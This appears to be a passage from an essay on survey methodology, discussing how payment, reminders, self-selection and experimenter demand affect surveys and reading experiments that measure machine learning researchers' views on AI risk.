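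The evidence that money offsets the effect of interest on who responds is weaker. *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (Groves, Couper, Presser and colleagues, 2006) reported further randomised experiments, with mixed results on whether incentives especially attract people with little interest in the topic. *The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys* (Singer and Ye, 2013) reviewed about a decade of research and found that money generally raised response rates more than gifts did, and that money sent in advance worked better than money promised for later. Few studies had checked whether incentives also reduced bias. An organiser can therefore be fairly confident that pay will bring more replies, but much less confident that the replies will be more typical.

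AI Impacts tested payment on AI researchers before its 2023 survey. It offered 50 dollars, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5 percent of the 20,066 addresses it had collected, and invited another 5 percent without an offer (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, so four days later the organisers sent paid invitations to the remaining 90 percent and extended the offer to the unpaid group, which ended the comparison.

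Each group had about 1,000 people, which is enough to test whether pay brings more replies but not whether it brings replies from people with different views. Suppose 100 people reply without pay and 150 with it. That difference is more than three standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If about 40 percent of those who reply are worried about AI, the difference in that percentage between the two groups has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Pay would have to change the percentage by more than 12 points before the organisers could rule out chance.

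Offering more money doesn't always raise the response rate. One of the survey's organisers recalled that an earlier offer of 100 dollars had, if anything, lowered it. That may have been chance, or perhaps a large sum from strangers looks like a scam.

Reminders are cheaper than fees and may raise response rates as much. AI Impacts got replies from 8 or 9 percent of researchers with various versions of its 2022 invitation, and from about 17 percent after several reminders. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports a survey of researchers that randomly varied incentives and reminders. Of the people who got neither, 1.9 percent responded, compared with about 4.5 percent of those who got both kinds of incentive and two reminders. Respondents had published and won grants over the previous twenty years at much the same rate as everyone invited, so they were not unusually junior or unsuccessful,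 though their opinions may still have been unrepresentative.

### Are paid samples more junior?

Surveys of AI researchers tend to miss senior people. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2019 survey of conference authors, used a lottery to give one respondent in ten a $250 gift card, which averaged $25 per respondent for about 17 minutes. The shorter version of the paper reports that respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which used data from the same survey, nevertheless found no "concerning levels of response bias".

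Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked up 369 people who had responded to the 2023 survey and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. Fifty dollars for 16 minutes is nearly 190 dollars an hour, which is a lot for a doctoral student but may not motivate a senior researcher at a large AI company.

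Pay isn't necessarily the reason, however, since senior people are busy even when the subject is their own work. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022) describes a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors about their own submissions. Among authors whom the conference had also invited to review papers, 28.9 percent answered a question about their chances of acceptance, compared with 21 percent of those invited as meta-reviewers, a more senior role.

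Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored the AI Impacts survey invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. She guessed that such surveys attract junior people and people who are keen to be heard. Even with the highest payment Gates could afford, Gates's sample would probably have been mostly junior.

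When authors were asked to rank their own papers in the same NeurIPS survey, 35.5 percent responded, a far higher rate than Gates got from authors at the same conference that year. Interest in the subject explains only part of the gap, because ranking your own papers takes much less time than an hour-long interview.

### Large surveys as a benchmark

Organisers of a small study can't question the people who turned them down, but they can compare their participants with those in larger surveys. AI Impacts has the longest series, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 wave. The University College London survey had over 4,000 respondents. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4 percent for a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which is apparently the same one.

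The next table compares four studies that recruited largely from conference authors.

| Study | Offer | Time | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates's interviews | An undisclosed sum | 40–60 minutes | Usually under 5% |
| Field | None mentioned | Under 15 minutes | About 10% |
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | A 1 in 10 chance of 250 dollars | 17 minutes | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues | 50 dollars | 16 minutes | 15% |

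The shorter studies had higher participation rates, but the rates don't rise consistently with pay. Even a neutral invitation to a fairly short survey can attract few participants. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 6.2 percent of the invited researchers took part, although the emails described it only as a survey about AI.

Comparing answers is more useful than comparing response rates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Russell's argument about systems with slightly wrong goals. Fifty-four percent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Most did not consider it more valuable to work on than other problems. Among Gates's interviewees, 58 percent had called the alignment argument valid at some point, and few wanted to work on alignment. Agreeing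 that an argument is valid is different from calling the problem important, but the comparison gives no sign that Gates's interviewees were unusually sympathetic.

Field's participants look slightly more concerned than the benchmark, with 77 percent agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In the 2023 survey, 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, as did 68 percent of the conference authors in 2019. But both surveys defined safety research broadly, so a researcher who cared only about reliable software could agree.

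The University College London survey seems to give a very different benchmark, perhaps because it recorded people's main worries rather than their estimates of extinction risk. Responsible AI UK reports that of the 3,718 people who answered an open question, 3.4 percent named existential risk as their main worry and 4 percent named alignment and control, while malicious use came first at 10.6 percent. Researchers can think there is a 5 percent chance of human extinction, the median answer to two of AI Impacts' three extinction questions, and still worry more about something they expect to happen next year. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. An organiser should therefore choose a benchmark based on nearly the same question as hers, preferably by copying the wording into her own study.

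### How much selection would it take?

The benchmarks are themselves self-selected, since 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 didn't respond. A little algebra shows how strong the selection would have to be to change the results. If a share *s* of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are *k* times as likely to respond as people who don't, the true share is

*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

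In the 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents put at least a 10 percent chance on extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as others, the true share would be about 23 percent. For the true share to be 20 percent, they would have to be about two and a half times as likely to respond. A difference that large seems unlikely, because the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

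AI Impacts can also check for self-selection, because it asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as in the whole sample. These people are unlikely to have responded out of a long-standing worry about AI, so the 5 percent median was not produced by respondents who had such a worry. A paid-reading experiment could easily add this question.

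Field's 77 percent is less reliable, because he told people at the start that the survey was about AI safety. If researchers who agreed with the statement were about 3.3 times as likely to take part as those who didn't, only half of those he invited would agree. In the invented example, the ratio without payment was 3.7.

### When the questions drive sceptics away

Thomas Dietterich declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions, so he would not have appeared in any of these calculations. According to Scientific American, he objected that for some questions respondents had to assume that machines able to beat humans at every task will eventually exist. He thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but thought the survey was mainly about how much to worry, and that researchers should do careful risk analysis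 instead.

AI Impacts estimated that about 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If the 2,778 respondents were the other 85 percent, about 490 people left. Even if all of them thought extremely bad outcomes had less than a 10 percent chance, the 38 percent above would fall only to about 32 percent. Many of them probably left for reasons unrelated to extinction, since they could see only three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned it.

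This doesn't count people who recognised the survey and never opened it. Dietterich said the questions were like those of previous years, so he evidently knew the survey already. In 2024, AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands invited used it, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research. If one in six people who declined had that objection, it would be a serious problem, but with 12 answers the true share could be anywhere from 2 to 48 percent.

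Nearly all respondents finished the 2023 survey, so few can have quit halfway through in disgust. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports that only 73 percent of respondents finished the 2022 survey. Yet the median answers on extinction were the same in both years, 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording. If most of the 2022 dropouts had been sceptics, the more complete 2023 sample should have given lower figures, unless opinion shifted towards concern at the same time.

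Some critics do take part. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, completed the survey and later regretted it because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Someone like him will probably refuse next time, a particular risk for a standing panel of researchers who criticise safety arguments.

The texts in a reading experiment can annoy people much more than a survey question can, which gives payment a clear advantage. The pilot paid raters only if they finished, so a reader who disliked Carlsmith's talk had a reason to stay and explain why. Field's participants apparently had no such reason, and about a fifth of them left at the reading stage.

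### Pleasing the person who pays

Participants who are paid after they finish are also waiting for money from someone whose hopes they can often guess, as the pilot's raters could. Even participants who expect to be paid whatever they write might not want to be rude to the person paying them.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured how strongly people respond to what experimenters hope to find. They used 11 standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with another person. The researchers told some participants that they expected a high answer and others that they expected a low one, and the two groups' answers differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. When the researchers asked for a high or low answer as a favour, the gap was about 0.6 standard deviations.

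With the pilot's spread of about 1.1 points, those gaps come to roughly 0.14 and 0.66 points on the seven-point scale. Each gap compares people pushed in opposite directions, so a push in one direction probably has about half the effect. Raters who guessed what Gates wanted might have raised his score by less than a tenth of a point, and even an open request might have raised it by only a third of a point. His talk would have needed about half a point to reach second place on liking, so by this measure politeness probably wasn't the whole explanation.

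Mummolo and Peterson (2019) found even less in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the treatment effects, and even a bonus for answering as the researchers expected did not consistently change them. Participants in such experiments usually see only one version of the material, so even those who want to help may not know which answer would.

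Both papers mostly concern strangers who answered online, and neither tested people who had exchanged friendly emails with the researcher or might meet her at a conference, so demand effects could be larger among Gates's participants. Mummolo and Peterson also studied differences between groups, where a general wish to please cancels out if it raises every group's answers equally, but an organiser with only one group can't remove the effect this way.

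Gates's follow-up with the interviewees had only one group, and 51 percent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. When answers to a yes-or-no question split about evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a gap of 0.13 standard deviations is 6.5 points. Subtracting half of that would lower the 51 percent to about 48. If the wish to please Gates affected answers as much as an open request for a favour would, the figure would be closer to 36 percent. Demand effects of either size would account for part of the result but not all of it.

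Gates saw that participants in the pilot criticised the texts freely in their comments. This is good evidence against a strong demand effect on the ratings as a whole, because people anxious to please were unlikely to be so hard on texts the organisers had chosen. It is weaker evidence about Gates's own talk, because people find it easier to criticise someone else's work, such as Carlsmith's, when Gates is the one asking.

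Organisers can reduce the problem quite cheaply. AI Impacts sent most of its rewards through an outside payment company. Organisers of a long reading study could also pay half the fee in advance. Singer and Ye's review suggests this would help recruitment too, though a few people would take the money and read nothing. Measuring the demand effect directly is much harder. If an organiser told half the participants that she expected more worry and the other half that she expected less, she would need about 1,900 people in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.13 standard deviations between the two groups.

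### Paid attention and chosen attention

A researcher who finds an essay irritating will usually stop reading. Payment gave researchers in the pilot a reason to finish, so their ratings show what researchers think of a text if they read it. An outreach worker who emails a link also needs to know how many recipients will read the text.

Suppose essay A raises readers' worry by 0.5 points on average, and essay B by 0.2. An experiment that pays people to read them would correctly show that A is more persuasive. But suppose an outreach worker sends each essay to 1,000 researchers without paying them, and 50 people finish A while 250 finish B. Essay A then adds 50 × 0.5 = 25 points of worry in total, and essay B adds 250 × 0.2 = 50, so the less persuasive essay has twice the total effect because more people read it.

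This calculation assumes that people who choose to read an essay react like people paid to read it, which may be wrong. People who choose to finish a long essay about extinction may already agree with it and so be unlikely to change their views much, or they may be unusually curious and so easier to persuade. The pilot's liking scores might be a better guide to which texts people will finish than to which will change their minds, although nobody has tested this.

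Paid reading is a good model for situations in which people can't easily stop, such as attending a doctoral seminar or reviewing a conference paper, but a poor one for cold email. Only 2.3 percent of the researchers Arkose emailed responded. If the same share of recipients finished essay A, average worry among all recipients would rise by about 0.01 points.

In *The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2022) report a larger study of people paid for their attention. In September 2020, they offered a random group of regular Fox News viewers 15 dollars an hour to watch CNN, which has a very different political slant, for up to seven hours a week, and used quizzes to check that they were watching. After about a month, the paid viewers knew more about stories that CNN had covered and Fox had not, and some of their political views had changed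 compared with those of the control group. The viewers were mostly committed conservatives, so the result suggests that people with firm opinions can change their minds.

When the payments stopped, most of the viewers went back to their old habits, and the effects had largely faded about two months later. Paid exposure had changed some of their beliefs without making them want to watch CNN. An ML researcher who finishes a set of readings likewise returns to colleagues, conferences and papers that rarely mention existential risk. But Fox News contradicted much of what the viewers had heard on CNN, whereas most ML papers contain no arguments against AI risk, so the researcher's new beliefs might last longer. When Alexander's blog readers read a single essay, much of its effect remained a month later.

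An organiser could study paid and voluntary reading in the same experiment. Before assigning the texts, she would show participants the titles and opening paragraphs and ask which texts they would finish if a colleague sent them. She would then pay each participant to read one text, chosen at random, and compare those who had said they would finish it with those who had said they would not. Some weeks later, she would ask what they had read about AI risk since being paid. This design needs many participants. If 150 people read a text and only one in ten would have finished it unpaid, the organiser has just 15 people from whom to estimate its effect on voluntary readers.
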